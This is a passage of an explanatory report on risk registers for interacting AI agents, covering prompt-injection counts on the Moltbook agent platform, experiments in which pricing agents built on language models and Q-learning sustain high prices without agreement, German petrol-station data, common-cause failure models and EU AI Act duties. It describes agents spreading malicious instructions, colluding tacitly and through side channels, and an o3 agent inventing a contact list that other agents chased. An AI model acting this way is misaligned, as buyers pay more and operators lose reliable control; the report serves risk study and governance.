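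This is also laboratory evidence, since no firm hired anyone. But the comparison covered hundreds of models, and the questions and résumés did not depend on an invented conversation between agents. The result is probably the strongest evidence here for a risk register, and it is a good reason not to treat agents from different suppliers as independent.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where AI agents post and reply, and it soon had more than 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people ran them, roughly 88 agents per person. Most of the agents were quiet. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) counted about 39,500 accounts that posted between 28 January and 13 February.

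Owners of agents on Moltbook write files that set each agent's personality and rules, but they do not approve every post. People can also post through an agent's account, so nobody can be sure which posts an AI wrote. Some agents run on software such as OpenClaw, which can let them access files and run commands on their owners' computers. Something an agent reads on Moltbook could therefore lead to harm elsewhere.

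The main concern is prompt injection, in which someone writes text so that an AI model treats it as an instruction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that Moltbook is especially exposed to cascading prompt injections because its agents constantly read each other's posts, so one agent's output becomes another's input.

*Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, reports 506 injection attempts in Moltbook's first 72 hours, about 2% of the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected. One actor made 61% of the attempts that came through the platform's programming interface. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler, one of the researchers, explains that the worst agents were following instructions to behave this way rather than inventing the behaviour themselves.

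10a Labs examined 228,684 posts over 17 days and classified 18.28% as harmful. Most of these contained manipulative rhetoric, a category that the researchers warn may be too broad. Only 1.48% were explicitly malicious, such as attempts to obtain passwords or persuade agents to install untrustworthy software. A cybersecurity expert reviewed these posts. Two spam campaigns produced thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute.

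Measured rates of prompt injection depend heavily on definitions and timing. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a self-published paper by a master's student, found injections in about 10% of 137,014 items, several times Simula's share. An earlier, smaller sample gave a higher rate, partly because of a single very active agent. An average from a site like this may mostly reflect what a few people were doing at the time.

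All three counts measure exposure to harmful text, not its spread. A cascade would require an agent to obey an instruction and pass it on to an agent with another owner, and the number of malicious posts does not show how often that happened. Moltbook is good evidence that people will try to manipulate other people's agents in large numbers, but much weaker evidence about how often they succeed.

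Wiz documented a failure in a component that all the agents shared. Moltbook had misconfigured its database, which allowed outsiders to read and change all the data on the platform, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. This ordinary security mistake would have been serious on any website, but on Moltbook an intruder could also have changed posts that agents were about to read. No owner could have found the fault by examining their own agent.

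These observations come from an open deployment that was unusual because it was new and lightly moderated, and many of its users were experimenting. *Form Without Function* (2026) records that Meta bought the site in March 2026, after these observations were made. A marketplace that checks its members and limits what they can post might have far fewer attacks.

### What to write under "likelihood"

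None of the experiments gives a number that a company could copy into its register. Researchers report failures per run, while a register usually needs the chance of a failure per year. They also designed many of the simulations to make a particular failure possible, and ran them only a few times. The news experiment had six failures in ten runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, even for a company using the same set-up.

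A small error rate can still mean many failures when a task is frequent. An agent that makes 10,000 hand-overs a year and mishandles 1% of them will mishandle about 100. At least one failure is almost certain, so the number of failures is more useful than the chance of having any. A company can estimate that number by testing the whole chain of agents and checking a sample of real transactions.

The table below rates likelihood in words because percentages would imply false precision where such tests don't exist. "High" means that a company should expect the failure until its own tests suggest otherwise, and "unknown" does not mean "low".

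| Risk | Source of evidence | Fair entry under "likelihood" |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts on an ambiguous request without asking | Laboratory, with GPT-4o | High, unless the agents have clear instructions to ask |
| Details change as agents pass them on | Laboratory; industry consultations | High if later agents can't see the original text, and probably low if they can |
| A group accepts a wrong majority or expert view | Laboratory | Possible; test again whenever the agents' instructions change |
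| Agents overuse a shared resource | Laboratory, including models from 2024 | High if nobody enforces a limit; unknown for the newest models |
| Agents on different models make the same mistake | Laboratory, with hundreds of models up to early 2025 | Higher than for independent failures; no annual figure |
| An agent meets a malicious instruction on an open platform | Open deployment | Almost certain if it reads many posts |
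| The agent obeys and passes the instruction to other owners' agents | Open deployment, but only counts of posts | Unknown |

The entry for meeting a malicious instruction can be calculated from the count by 10a Labs. If 1.48% of posts are malicious, an agent that reads 100 random posts has about a 77% chance (1 − 0.9852^100) of meeting at least one malicious post. After 300 posts, the chance is about 99%.

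None of these studies tested a loop like the one that caused the antibiotic shortage. The hospital group and the wholesaler could estimate its likelihood with fairly little effort by running last year's demand through both agents' rules and counting the shortages, but each company would have to show the other its agent's rules.

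## Can pricing agents raise prices without an agreement?

Pricing agents can raise prices without an agreement in simulated markets, and data from German petrol stations suggest that pricing software has had a similar effect in a real market. This is tacit collusion, or collusion without communication. It can happen without any agent being faulty, and it makes money for the companies whose agents do it.

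Companies have used pricing software for years, and some now use generative AI. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

### Why undercutting stops paying

Suppose two wholesalers sell similar boxes of surgical gloves, which cost them £1 each. Each wholesaler has its own AI agent, which sets its price once a week and can see the other's price. The figures below are invented, but they follow a standard demand formula that economists also use to test pricing agents.

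| Prices | Boxes sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge £1.47 | 47 each | £22 each |
| Both charge £1.92 | 37 each | £34 each |
| One charges £1.66, the other £1.92 | 62 and 22 | £41 and £20 |

The competitive price is £1.47, because when both wholesalers charge it, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both would charge £1.92.

When both charge £1.92, each agent could earn more for a week by undercutting the other. The most profitable cut is to £1.66, which raises that wholesaler's profit from £34 to £41. But suppose the rival drops to £1.47 the next week, and the first agent has to match it. Each wholesaler then earns £22. Over the two weeks, the one that cut its price first earns £63, instead of the £68 it could have earned by staying at £1.92. An agent that predicts this response has no reason to undercut, so both prices stay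 at £1.92.

The result depends on how much the sellers value future profits. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of £1 earned next week. If a price cut would bring both prices down to £1.47 for good, keeping the high price is worthwhile when

34 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (41 − 34) / (41 − 22), or about 0.37. Almost any company values next week's profit more than that, but an agent with instructions to maximise this week's profit would undercut.

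The agents also have to reach the high price without discussing it. If one agent alone raises its price from £1.47 to £1.92, its weekly profit falls to £12, while its rival's rises to £37. The rival earns more while this lasts, so it has reason to follow only if the first agent is otherwise likely to lower its price again. If the rival follows, the first agent recovers its £10 loss within a week. Human sellers sometimes raise prices this way, and economists wanted to know whether software could learn to do so unaided.

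### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning, a simple and fairly old form of AI. Each seller's algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. It kept a score for each choice in each of the 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in total. After each round, it updated one of them:

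new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The algorithms chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the ones with the highest scores. They had no information about the market and no instruction to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competitive profit) to 100% (monopoly profit). In the glove market, a weekly profit of £28 per wholesaler would be 50%. Pairs of algorithms reached between 70% and 90%, depending on their learning settings. With one typical combination of settings, the average over 1,000 sessions was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

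High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn the best price. The researchers therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually took five to seven rounds to recover. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms were set to give little weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%. Both results fit the logic of the glove example.

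The main weakness is that the algorithms learn slowly. In one typical set-up, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares this with German petrol stations, which change their prices about once an hour. At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices began to rise much earlier. The 2026 paper tries to overcome the slowness with a newer learning method.

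### Language models

Language models don't need this training period, because they already contain some knowledge of markets. Fish and colleagues placed two agents running on GPT-4 in essentially the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It wasn't told whether its competitor was a person or a program.

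The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit. In one version of the instructions, they also told the agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In another, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. They ran each version 21 times, giving both agents the same instructions.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The profitability version produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the maximum. The version that mentioned undercutting produced an average profit of 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly. On the scale that Calvano and colleagues used, that average is 55% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit.

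A manager could write either version without thinking about collusion, and asking the model wouldn't reveal the risk. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing advice would lead a seller to collude, it said no. A careful company might record that answer as reassurance, but it would be little evidence of how the agent would behave against a rival.

In their notes, agents with the profitability instructions mentioned price wars more often, usually as something to avoid. The researchers then restarted past runs from an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices than it had with its original notes, so concern about price wars at least partly caused the high prices.

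Telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones may not be an effective control. When Fish and colleagues added this instruction to the undercutting version, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Agents given the instruction mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as those without it, perhaps because it drew their attention to the future.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The more capable model still charged an average price of 1.79, about 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

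### Do real rivals resemble the simulated ones?

Most of these experiments used identical agents, but real competitors differ in their software, data and aims. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these differences matter. Most agents in the study ran on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
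|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to competitors' past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One language-model agent and one Q-learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results are good evidence that pricing agents won't collude everywhere. Collusion was weaker when the agents had unequal patience or data, and five sellers barely sustained it. But three sellers reached higher prices than two, although they took longer. A difference in model size hardly weakened collusion, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will compete just because a rival uses a smaller model.

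When Fish and colleagues gave one agent the profitability instructions and the other the undercutting instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. Calvano and colleagues found that unequal costs and random changes in demand reduced the profit gain but did not eliminate it.

All these markets are much simpler than real ones, with only a few sellers and with customers whose behaviour follows a formula. More realistic markets could change the effect on buyers. For example, Keppo and colleagues note that prices may behave differently when sellers also bid for advertising. On the other hand, Fish and colleagues prevented their agents from exchanging messages. They cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

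### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting this software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

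Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which stations used the software. They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

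Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether headquarters was encouraging adoption, then estimated the effect of the adoption that resulted from this encouragement. This method is reasonable, but it works only if the encouragement did not affect a station's margins except through adoption.

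Sources differ on the size of the effect. In a summary of the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, report that adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted. Assad's 2020 working paper gave lower figures of 9% in all markets with competition and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. Hammond and colleagues repeat these older figures. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which advertises a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for markets with two or three stations.

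These are all increases in margins, not in pump prices. If a station's margin were 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add about 3 cents to the price of a litre.

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which is probably the strongest sign that the software weakened competition. If it had only become better at predicting demand, those stations should have benefited too. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, which leaves the rival little time to profit. Margins at stations with competitors rose gradually, as they might if the algorithms were learning.

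The petrol figures are strong evidence that competition weakened, but how it weakened is less clear. Hammond and colleagues take the figures as strong evidence that the algorithms colluded. However, researchers could not examine the software or tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any petrol brand or software company. The petrol study also predates pricing agents built on language models, so it can't show how common tacit collusion is among them.

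### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies only to a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar rule. A seller that independently watches a rival's prices and adjusts its own does not normally break these rules. Clark and Ershov conclude that a company would not break competition law in most jurisdictions merely by independently adopting pricing software.

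*Learning to Charge More* (2025) observes that US cases over pricing algorithms have so far involved alleged agreements. The best-known cases concern RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. Tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023, alleging that RealPage helped landlords coordinate higher rents. The US Department of Justice's case focused on competitors sharing information. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, addresses pricing algorithms that several businesses share, but it too requires an agreement or coercion. Neither these cases nor the California law would clearly cover the two glove wholesalers if they bought their agents separately and shared no private data.

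Using AI is no excuse where there is an agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is responsible for illegal pricing even when an algorithm set the prices. Fish and colleagues quote a similar warning that Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice gave in May 2026: "'The model did it' is not compliance". Glad also argued that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology.

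Officials have considered going further. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of algorithmic collusion emerged, companies accused of illegal conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to that conduct. In 2019, a UK expert panel suggested that the law might need to change if evidence grew that algorithms were colluding tacitly. The petrol study and the experiments with language models have since added to that evidence.

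Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could regulate pricing algorithms by testing them in simulated markets and flagging any that punish price cuts. This might work for a simple program, but a language model's pricing strategy is not written in its code and can change with a few words of instruction. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain high prices without punishing anyone, so a test for punishment alone would miss them.

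### The harm missing from the seller's register

When both wholesalers charge £1.92, each earns £12 a week more than it would under competition. Hospitals pay £33 a week more for the 73 boxes they still buy, and go without another 21. In a register that follows NIST's approach, the hospitals' losses would count only if they also hurt the wholesaler.

The wholesaler's register might therefore include the risk that a competition authority investigates its pricing agent. If the likelihood is 1% a year and the impact is £2 million in fines and legal costs, the exposure would be £20,000 a year. If the company's lawyers decide that the agent's behaviour is legal, the company may lower the likelihood or close the entry, although hospitals would still be paying £1.92. Since ISO's definition of risk includes favourable effects, the register could also list the extra profit as an opportunity.

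Measures that reduce a seller's legal risk can also differ from those that reduce the harm. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises companies not to disclose information about their pricing algorithms, because authorities could see disclosure as communication with competitors. The advice may be legally sound, but following it makes high prices harder for outsiders to explain. Keppo and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A seller could easily add such an instruction, but it would lose its extra profit if the instruction worked.

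Reid and colleagues focus on failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The glove wholesalers have a different problem, because either could bring prices down by telling its agent to charge £1.47 whatever the other does. That wholesaler would lose £12 a week if the other matched its price. The wholesalers may not realise that their agents are colluding, since neither knows the other's costs or instructions, and rising profits look like good performance. The hospital group can see that gloves have become more expensive, but it can't see why.

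An entry that captured the harm might read: "Each wholesaler's agent responds to a price cut with one of its own, so both stop cutting prices. Hospitals pay about 31% more for gloves." Estimating that figure would require sales and cost data from both wholesalers. Assad and colleagues were able to study petrol prices because German stations have to report them to a public database. Pricing software can also use that database to track every rival's prices, so requiring wholesalers to publish theirs could make collusion easier both to detect and to sustain.

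## Why do separate registers miss these risks?

Either glove wholesaler could have recorded what its agent was doing to hospitals, but it would have needed its rival's data and had no commercial reason to ask for them. Most interaction risks involve one or more similar obstacles: the harm can't be divided among the agents, no participant sees the whole pattern, no participant can stop it, or no participant gains enough from prevention to pay for it.

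### Harm that does not divide among agents

In NIST's scheme, an organisation builds its overall register by combining the registers of its parts. This works well when each part carries its own share of the risk. If two warehouses each have an expected fire loss of £10,000 a year, their combined expected loss is £20,000.

The loss from the antibiotic shortage can't be divided into such shares. Suppose the shortage costs the clinic £50,000. It would not have happened if the hospital group's agent had ordered a fixed amount, or if the wholesaler's agent had quoted a fixed delivery time, so each company seems responsible for the full £50,000. Adding these gives £100,000, twice the actual loss, while testing each agent alone shows no loss. The companies could agree to split the loss equally, but neither would find its £25,000 share by examining its own agent.

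Better records would not always let investigators trace a harm to a single agent. Reid and colleagues point out that when many reasonable actions combine to cause a harm, investigators can attribute it only to the whole group.

This can happen inside a single company. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the same institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) assumed that one organisation controlled every agent, and still warned that a collection of safe agents may not be a safe collection. However, such an organisation can test all its agents together and record the result in one register.

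Many interaction risks can be divided among separate registers, at least roughly. If the hospital's pack-size error delays another drug, for example, an investigator can trace the delay to the error, and the hospital group can add the delay to an existing entry. The argument that separate registers miss interaction risks is strongest for harms that involve no fault.

Company law deals with a version of this problem by holding a firm liable as a single entity instead of dividing the blame among employees. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) draw this comparison in *Distributional AGI Safety* and think similar legal structures could work for groups of agents. But the hospital's and wholesaler's agents have no common firm to hold liable, so someone would have to create one or choose a party to take its place.

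### Patterns that no participant can see

A company can log everything its agents do and still not understand the wider system of agents they interact with. Reid and colleagues call this the "population-scale monitoring gap". Each company keeps its logs and monitoring tools in-house, and these aren't compatible with other companies' by default. A company also can't see which model another company's agent uses unless an agreement requires disclosure.

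If a malicious instruction were spreading between companies, each company might notice only an unexpected request or an oddly worded message. None of these would seem important alone, but together they would show the attack spreading.

The gap also limits testing. A company usually can't test a supplier's agent in its own laboratory, so it may have to build a stand-in, perhaps from a copy of its own agent. The results depend on the company's assumptions about the supplier. If the hospital group assumed that wholesalers quote fixed delivery times, it would find nothing wrong.

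Someone other than the participants may see more. A marketplace can check whether supposedly independent sellers change their prices together, and outside economists did something similar with Germany's public database of petrol prices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of agents might be easier to govern than one powerful AI system, because regulators could watch the agents' transactions instead of trying to interpret the system's internal workings.

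But somebody has to be able to collect those transactions, and on the open web no platform sits between the agents. Companies could volunteer their data to help build a partial picture, but Reid and colleagues consider the methods for this to be at an early stage.

### A hundred identical entries

Even a perfect record of a company's own faults doesn't show how many other companies will fail on the same day. Suppose a hundred companies each run an agent with a 0.1% chance of a fault each day. One company's fault is minor because its customers can go elsewhere for a day, but if ten or more companies fail at once, many customers won't be able to.

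If the faults are independent, the chance of exactly k faults in a day is

C(100, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k firms from a hundred. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about 2 in 10^17. Nobody needs to plan for that.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's faults come from a model they all share, and these faults affect every agent at once. All hundred then fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 a day, or about once in 27 years. Each agent's other faults remain independent and have a probability of 0.0009 a day, so its total fault probability is still 0.001 a day.

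| | Independent faults | A tenth of faults from a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent fails on a given day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of faults a day across all firms | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that ten or more fail on the same day | About 2 in 10^17 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all hundred fail on the same day | 1 in 10^300 | About 1 in 10,000 |

Every firm's register would look the same in both cases. Each firm would expect about ten faults over 27 years. Its own log would not show that one of them had hit every other firm on the same day, although the firm would probably learn that from the news.

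Pooling the logs would probably not reveal the danger for years. There is about a 69% chance that no shared failure happens in the first ten years, and until one does, the pooled logs would look much like those of independent agents. A list of the firms that use the same model would show the danger from the start.

This calculation uses the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. For n agents that each fail with probability p,

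chance that all fail = βp + (1 − βp) × [(1 − β)p]^n.

With a hundred agents, the second term is negligible and the answer is close to βp. The earlier example of ten hospitals with the same faulty model was the extreme case, where β = 1.

The nuclear industry led the development of methods for analysing common-cause failures, because a shared cause can disable a reactor's backup equipment along with the main equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

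*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI agents that check other agents' work, and a worked example gives a β of about 0.46. With that value, the hundred firms would all fail together about once in six years. The 0.46 applies to errors that a checker misses, so it isn't an estimate for other kinds of fault, but the example shows how much β affects how often the firms would all fail together.

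The model also makes strong assumptions. All the agents have the same fault rate and the same β, and neither changes over time. Each fault affects either one agent or all of them, and the shared faults occur independently of the single-agent faults. Real agents would probably be less uniform, because companies give them different instructions and tools.

Suppose instead that the shared fault appears ten times as often, on one day in a thousand, but has only a 10% chance of stopping each agent. A tenth of each agent's faults still come from the shared model, so the registers look the same. All hundred agents would almost never fail together, but ten or more would fail on the same day about once in five years. The beta-factor model would overestimate how severe the worst day is and underestimate how often bad days happen.

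Reliability engineers have other models for such partial failures. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, tested repair policies on 31 failure models that all had the same beta factor for any pair of components. Models with the same beta factor can still differ in how many components fail at once.

It may also be hard to find out what the agents share. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) notes that agents on different models often share a prompt template, evidence source or training data. In experiments for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), changing the model made agents less likely to fail together but did not make them independent.

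*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) describes a simulation in which at least two of three agents had to approve an action. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action in 97.3% of cases. Changing only the models lowered this to 96.8%, while giving the agents separate routes to the evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed the shared fault into the simulation, so these figures are not estimates for real agents, but they do suggest that a register should record an agent's data sources as well as its model.

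### Failures that no participant can stop

If one of the hundred firms discovers a fault in the shared model, it can switch off its own agent, but the other ninety-nine may still fail. Similarly, a company that has passed on a malicious instruction can't clean another company's systems. It also can't reverse a deal with another organisation, or recover data that has reached one, on its own. It has to rely on cooperation, contracts or the courts, which are much slower than the agents.

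Some failures could spread through several marketplaces, identity services and model libraries, so no single operator could stop them. Parts of a solution already exist. Stock exchanges can pause trading, and software libraries can withdraw a faulty release. But Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought the operators together to coordinate such measures across platforms. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other people's business.

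This argument is much weaker for small groups. Either company could have ended the antibiotic loop alone, and either glove wholesaler could have cut its prices. In these cases, companies fail to act because they don't know they should or because they have no reason to.

The argument is also weaker where one operator controls the environment, although control doesn't guarantee a quick response. Reid and colleagues describe an incident at AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

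A person eventually ended the search. The operator banned o3 after months of similar inventions, but could enforce the ban only on its own platform.

### Prevention that mostly benefits others

Each of the hundred firms could buy a backup agent that runs on a different model and uses different data. Suppose the backup costs £10,000 a year and never shares the main agent's fault. On a day when all hundred firms fail, each firm's failure does £500,000 of damage: £100,000 to the firm itself and £400,000 to customers and suppliers. Such a day has about a 3.6% chance of happening each year.

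One firm's backup would therefore prevent an average of £18,000 of damage a year, well above its cost. But only £3,600 of that damage would fall on the firm itself, so a firm that considers only its own losses won't buy the backup. If all hundred firms reason this way, they save £1 million a year on backups but leave £1.8 million a year of expected damage in place, even though each may have followed its own risk process correctly.

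Competition can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, it may lose business to less careful competitors. Similarly, Reid and colleagues say that a company that limits its agents' use of a shared resource soon gets less of it than companies that don't. Prevention would also mean less profit for the glove wholesalers.

Sometimes a company has enough reason to pay for the backup. In this example, a firm would buy it for its own protection if it stood to lose more than about £280,000 on the bad day. A company that ran most of the agents might also bear enough of the damage to buy it.

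Outsiders can change the incentives too. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more, and fees for agents that harm others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone. A marketplace could charge it a high fee for adding data that is 95% redundant. The researchers accept that such harm is often hard to estimate in advance.

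Reid and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's research, which found that communities can keep shared resources from collapsing through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. These measures still need somebody to monitor use and enforce the quotas.

### Abilities that no single agent has

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an extreme version of emergent agency, in which a group gains abilities that none of its members has. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass work to one another.

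In their simpler example, four agents produce a financial report. One searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a fourth coordinates the work and writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do it alone.

Separate registers miss these risks because developers test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025. A developer might add safeguards only when one of its own models passes a threshold for a dangerous ability. Suppose a dangerous task has three independent steps, and each of three models succeeds at a different step 90% of the time and at the other two only 5% of the time. Alone, each model completes the task in 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.2%, of attempts. If each model does the step it is good at, the group succeeds in 0.9^3, or about 73%, of attempts. If the threshold is a 20% success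 rate and each model has a different developer, all three developers would record a low risk even though the group exceeds the threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for stable, closely connected groups of agents and for "collective capability signatures", meaning tasks that a network of agents routinely completes but no member can complete alone. They also suggest monitoring trends, because if the network's abilities grow gradually, there may be no clear moment when it passes a threshold.

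The patchwork AGI is a hypothesis about large future networks, offered without an example. Individual models have also become much more capable since late 2025, which makes teams of specialists less necessary for many tasks. The narrower claim about thresholds has better support. In the earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues, two models together often produced insecure code that each rarely produced alone. A developer can test teams of its own models but would struggle to test every combination with competitors' models.

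### Could each company just add a line?

A specific entry about interaction with other agents would be useful in a company's register. "Interaction with other agents" alone is too vague to assess, but one of the hundred firms could write, "A fault in our agent's model stops our agent and those of other firms that use the model, so customers have nowhere else to go."

| Field | What the firm could record | What would still be missing |
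|---|---|---|
| Description | The model and data sources its agent relies on | Which other firms rely on them |
| Likelihood | A 0.1% chance each day that its own agent fails | The chance that many agents fail together |
| Impact | Its own loss of £100,000 | The £400,000 loss to others, unless it chose to include it |
| Response | A backup agent, or staff who can take over | Any assurance that other firms have a backup |
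| Risk owner | Its head of operations | Anyone with authority over all hundred agents |

The line could still lead to sensible precautions, such as a cap on unusual orders or a rule against following instructions from unknown agents. It might be enough for a company that controls all the agents, since it could test them together and change any of them.

Collecting a hundred such lines would not be enough by itself. Even if every firm somehow knew that it had a 3.6% chance each year of losing £100,000 in a shared failure, their expected losses would add up to only £360,000 a year, a fifth of the expected damage. The entries also wouldn't show whether the firms had described one event or a hundred unrelated ones. To tell, a reader would need entries from enough of the firms to see the overlap, with each entry naming the firm's model, the version and its main data sources.

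## What must AI developers and deployers record today?

AI laws and standards require companies to record a good deal about their own models and agents, but they rarely cover what happens between agents that belong to different companies. Some of these rules are binding, others are voluntary, and the rest are advice. Companies sometimes follow the voluntary rules to earn a certificate or to show more easily that they have obeyed the law.

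### Developers under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely along the value chain. This differs from the term's usual meaning in finance, where it refers to failures that spread from one institution to others.

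Some interaction risks would probably fail this test. The Q-learning algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied raised prices with only a few thousand stored scores, so tacit collusion is not specific to advanced models. The antibiotic shortage needed only two simple rules. A malicious instruction that very capable agents pass between thousands of companies would be more likely to qualify.

The Act's preamble is broader. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and a possible chain reaction that harms an entire city or field of activity. Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they don't create duties of their own.

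The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks, but following the Code of Practice is only one way to meet the Act's requirements, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty to assess these risks on 2 August 2026.

A developer that follows the Code first lists the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. It always includes four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

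Interaction with other AI systems is not one of the four risks, but the list of possible sources includes "colluding" with them, "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" and, more generally, interactions with them. A developer therefore has to consider collusion as a possible cause of a risk it has already listed, but it doesn't have to give collusion its own entry.

This is a reasonable way to treat a mechanism, for the same reasons that "network effects" makes a poor register entry. But the first step is weak because a developer starts with what its own model could do. It may never list a harm that arises only when two companies' agents interact, even if neither agent is faulty.

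The Code also classes collusion and miscoordination as "propensities", or tendencies of a model, which is only partly right. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion also depended heavily on the number of sellers, so a developer that measured its model's tendency to collude in one market would learn little about its tendency to collude in another.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models "and not AI systems", although developers should take into account the software likely to surround a model. They must test the model with tools and software that match those they expect it to have. The Code's appendix on testing does not mention other companies' agents.

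### What EU developers write down

Under the Code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, senior executives such as the head of research or head of product own the systemic risks from their company's models. Another executive, who does not run those activities, monitors how the company manages the risks, and a board committee oversees the whole process. A head of product can usually delay or withdraw the company's own model, but none of these owners has authority over a competitor's.

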